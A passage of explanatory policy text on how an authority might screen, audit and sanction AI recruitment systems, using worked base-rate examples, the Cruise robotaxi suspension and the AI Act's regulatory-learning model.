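Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 systems breach the rules. The authority starts with a screen, a short automated test that it runs on every system through a customer's account. The screen has a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 90 percent, which means that it correctly clears 90 percent of the systems that comply. It flags

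0.80 × 50 + 0.10 × 950 = 40 + 95 = 135 systems.

Only 40 of the 135 are in breach, or about 30 percent. The authority then audits all the flagged systems, using a more careful method with a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 98 percent. The audit confirms

0.90 × 40 + 0.02 × 95 = 36 + 1.9 ≈ 38 breaches.

| Result | In breach | Compliant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared by the screen | 10 | 855 | 865 |
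| Flagged, then cleared by the audit | 4 | 93 | 97 |
| Flagged, then confirmed by the audit | 36 | 2 | 38 |
| All systems | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

A flag therefore justifies asking questions but not imposing a fine, since seven in ten flagged systems comply. After the audit, about 95 percent of confirmed findings are correct, which is enough to require a fix in most cases. The two firms wrongly found in breach should still be able to challenge the result before they face a penalty. Fourteen systems that do breach the rules remain on sale.

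These percentages depend on how common breaches are. If only 10 of the 1,000 systems were in breach, the same screen would flag 107, of which just 8 would be in breach. A screen copied from another industry may therefore be far less useful, even if it catches the same share of breaches and wrongly flags the same share of compliant systems.

#### Random inspections

If the authority inspects only the systems that the screen flagged, it will never find out about the ten that the screen missed. It also won't know how common breaches are, because it will count only the ones its tests can detect. Firms may also learn what triggers a flag and adjust their products to avoid it.

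If the authority audits 100 of the 865 cleared systems at random, it can expect to find one real breach and make two false findings, because the audit wrongly fails 2 percent of compliant systems. A finding against a cleared system is therefore only about 35 percent likely to be correct, compared with 95 percent for a flagged system. The authority should confirm findings against cleared systems with another method before acting on them.

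The random audits are useful mainly for estimating how many breaches the screen misses. If they found ten real breaches instead of one, there would probably be more than 80 among the cleared systems, and the screen would need urgent repair. If they found none, there could still be about 25.

#### When both tests have the same blind spot

Random inspections work only if the audit can detect what the screen misses. Suppose the ten missed systems all mark down translated CVs, and both the screen and the audit use only CVs originally written in English. The authority could audit all 865 cleared systems without detecting any of the ten, and would wrongly conclude that its screen had missed nothing.

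A shared error can also make false findings look well supported. The calculation above assumed that the audit would repeat only 2 percent of the screen's 95 false alarms. If 19 of those alarms came from a mistake in a set of CVs that the audit also used, the audit would confirm all 19. The number of confirmed findings would rise from 38 to about 57, and only 64 percent of them would be correct.

The random inspections should therefore use different evidence, such as an employer's hiring records or interviews with rejected applicants. Having different people design the screen and the audit also helps, because agreement between two tests is strong evidence only when they could have gone wrong in different ways.

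### From evidence to enforcement

The enforcement pyramid, in which regulators start with persuasion and move up to tougher sanctions, depends on two kinds of evidence. Test results show whether a system breaches the rules and how much harm it does. The firm's conduct shows whether it will fix the problem without being forced to.

| What the authority knows | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| The screen flagged the system | Ask for an explanation and records, then audit |
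| The audit confirmed a breach and the firm cooperates | Agree on a correction and a deadline, then retest |
| The firm missed the deadline or repeated the breach | Issue a binding order, then a fine |
| The firm falsified records or altered its answers for testers | Impose a heavier fine, inspect without warning and demand deeper access |
| Serious harm continues and the firm cannot or will not stop it | Suspend or withdraw the system |

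Hiding a minor fault can justify a tougher response than reporting a larger one, because the authority can no longer rely on the firm's own evidence. A high number of self-reported incidents is not by itself a reason to escalate.

The authority needs more than a passed retest before it reduces supervision. A provider that knows which 500 CVs the audit used could correct the program's treatment of those CVs and little else, so the retest should use new cases. The authority could then check the program's real decisions for several months before returning to ordinary supervision. Cooperation can justify lighter supervision in future, but it doesn't undo past harm. The authority can answer Karen Yeung's objection that cooperative firms may be punished too lightly by basing the penalty mainly on the harm and the level of supervision mainly on the firm's conduct.

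#### Urgent harm

Urgent danger changes the order, because the authority may have to stop a system before knowing exactly what went wrong. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi hit a woman in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. The robotaxi stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars 22 days later. The department judged the cars unsafe for public use and said the company had misrepresented safety information.

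One crash is poor evidence of how often Cruise's cars crash, but this one revealed that the car could start moving again with a person trapped underneath, and every car with the same software might do the same. Doubts about Cruise's honesty also made it harder to rely on the company's assurances. The suspension still allowed Cruise to test its cars with a safety driver at the wheel.

Stopping a system can be harmful too. Suppose a screen flags a hospital's sepsis alert, and there is a 30 percent chance that the flag is correct. A faulty alert would harm one patient a day, while a sound one would prevent harm to one patient every two days. If the audit takes 20 days, the expected harm from each choice is:

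- Leaving the alert on: 0.3 × 20 = 6 patients.
- Switching it off: 0.7 × 10 = 7 patients.

On these figures, the authority should leave the alert on, warn doctors immediately and speed up the audit. If a faulty alert harmed five patients a day, leaving it on would harm 30, and the authority should suspend it. The figures will often be guesses, but estimating them forces the authority to consider both risks. The authority can also consider a partial suspension, such as switching the alert off only in the emergency department or keeping a robotaxi off the road on wet nights.

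An emergency suspension should be temporary and should not count as proof of a breach. The authority can set a date to review it and state what evidence would allow the system to return.

### Revising the tests and the rules

A finding can reveal a fault in the system, the test or the rule. If the random inspections show that a program marks down translated CVs, the provider has to correct the program, and the authority has to add translated CVs to its screen. If the program meets every legal requirement and still treats these applicants unfairly, the requirements may have to change.

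Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026), in *The Bathtub of European AI Governance*, describe how such lessons could travel through the institutions of the AI Act. They call this regulatory learning, and their model has three levels:

1. At the micro level, providers and deployers test their systems and produce evidence.
2. At the meso level, national authorities, notified bodies, standards organisations and the AI Office turn the law into practical requirements. They also collect evidence from below and pass it up.
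3. At the macro level, the European Commission uses the evidence to revise the rules.

The "bathtub" is a diagram from sociology in which influence runs down one side, from the law to individual firms, and back up the other. The model slightly simplifies the top level, because the Commission can issue detailed rules under the Act but needs the European Parliament and the Council to amend the Act itself.

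Deckenbrunnen and colleagues examine three sources of evidence: self-assessment, sandboxes and assessment by notified bodies. National authorities must share what they learn from sandboxes, and notified bodies also report to authorities. In their model, lessons from self-assessment reach authorities only indirectly, for example through a provider that happens to sit on the Advisory Forum or help to write standards. This is a serious gap, because providers will assess most of the listed high-risk uses themselves. The three sources also cover mainly the period before release, so an authority would have to add what it learns from incident reports and inspections.

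Evidence from different firms is hard to combine if they measure different things under the same name. One recruitment company might report a "fairness ratio" of 0.95 based on average scores, while another reports 0.95 based on who gets an interview. The average of the two numbers would mean nothing. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues therefore propose technical test environments with shared definitions and machine-readable reports. They have not tested whether this would improve the rules. However, a mistake in a shared measure would create the same blind spot in every country. Authorities could reduce this risk by leaving part of each assessment open to other methods.

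A provider may update its software every week, while the Act provides for some legislative reviews only every four years. Decisions that are easy to reverse can therefore change first. An authority can add a case to its screen within days of a single credible incident, and can revise its guidance after seeing the same problem at several firms. Legislators should usually wait for evidence from many firms, ideally including a regulatory experiment, before creating a new legal duty. When the authority changes its screen, it should keep some of the old cases so that it can tell whether the systems have improved or the test has become easier.

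Regulators have started to revise the UN rules on automated driving before the binding version has come into force. GlobalAutoRegs lists a guidance document from November 2026, a series of workshops on applying the rules, and a second phase of amendments. The motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules but considers them a beginning, since the "true test" will come from experience on the road (FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026)).

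Japan raised one of the hardest items on the list, "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model does everything from recognising a pedestrian to deciding when to brake. Engineers may be unable to reproduce such a system's mistake or find its cause, which would weaken any safety case that depends on explaining collisions. The Netherlands has presented the idea of an audited management system for AI, so that each model update would not need separate approval. This would save a lot of work, but it would also make approval depend even more on a company's procedures, and critics of the current rules already dislike that dependence.

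#### What limited staff can do

Suppose the authority with 1,000 recruitment systems has only enough staff for 60 audits a year. If it chose them at random, it would expect to confirm about 3 real breaches. Choosing them from the 135 flagged systems would raise this to 16, so the screen is well worth having. But more than half of the flagged systems would then wait at least a year for an audit, so the authority should start with those that affect the most people or could do the worst damage.

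If the authority set aside 10 of the 60 audits for systems that the screen cleared, it would confirm about three fewer breaches a year. It would also be slow to learn how common breaches are among the cleared systems. Ten clean audits are compatible with a breach rate of up to 26 percent, and it would take five years of clean results to lower that limit to about 6 percent. Several countries could learn faster by inspecting the same products and sharing the results, as long as they used the same definition of a breach.

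Reading the evidence can take as much time as collecting it. If each of the 1,000 providers sent a 200-page monitoring report every year, and an official could read 100 pages a day, the authority would need about nine full-time readers, equal to a quarter of the staff of the EU's whole evaluation unit in August 2026. Standard digital reports would let software pick out missing data and sudden changes, so officials could spend their time on cases that need judgement. An authority that cannot read the reports it already receives should fix this before demanding more.
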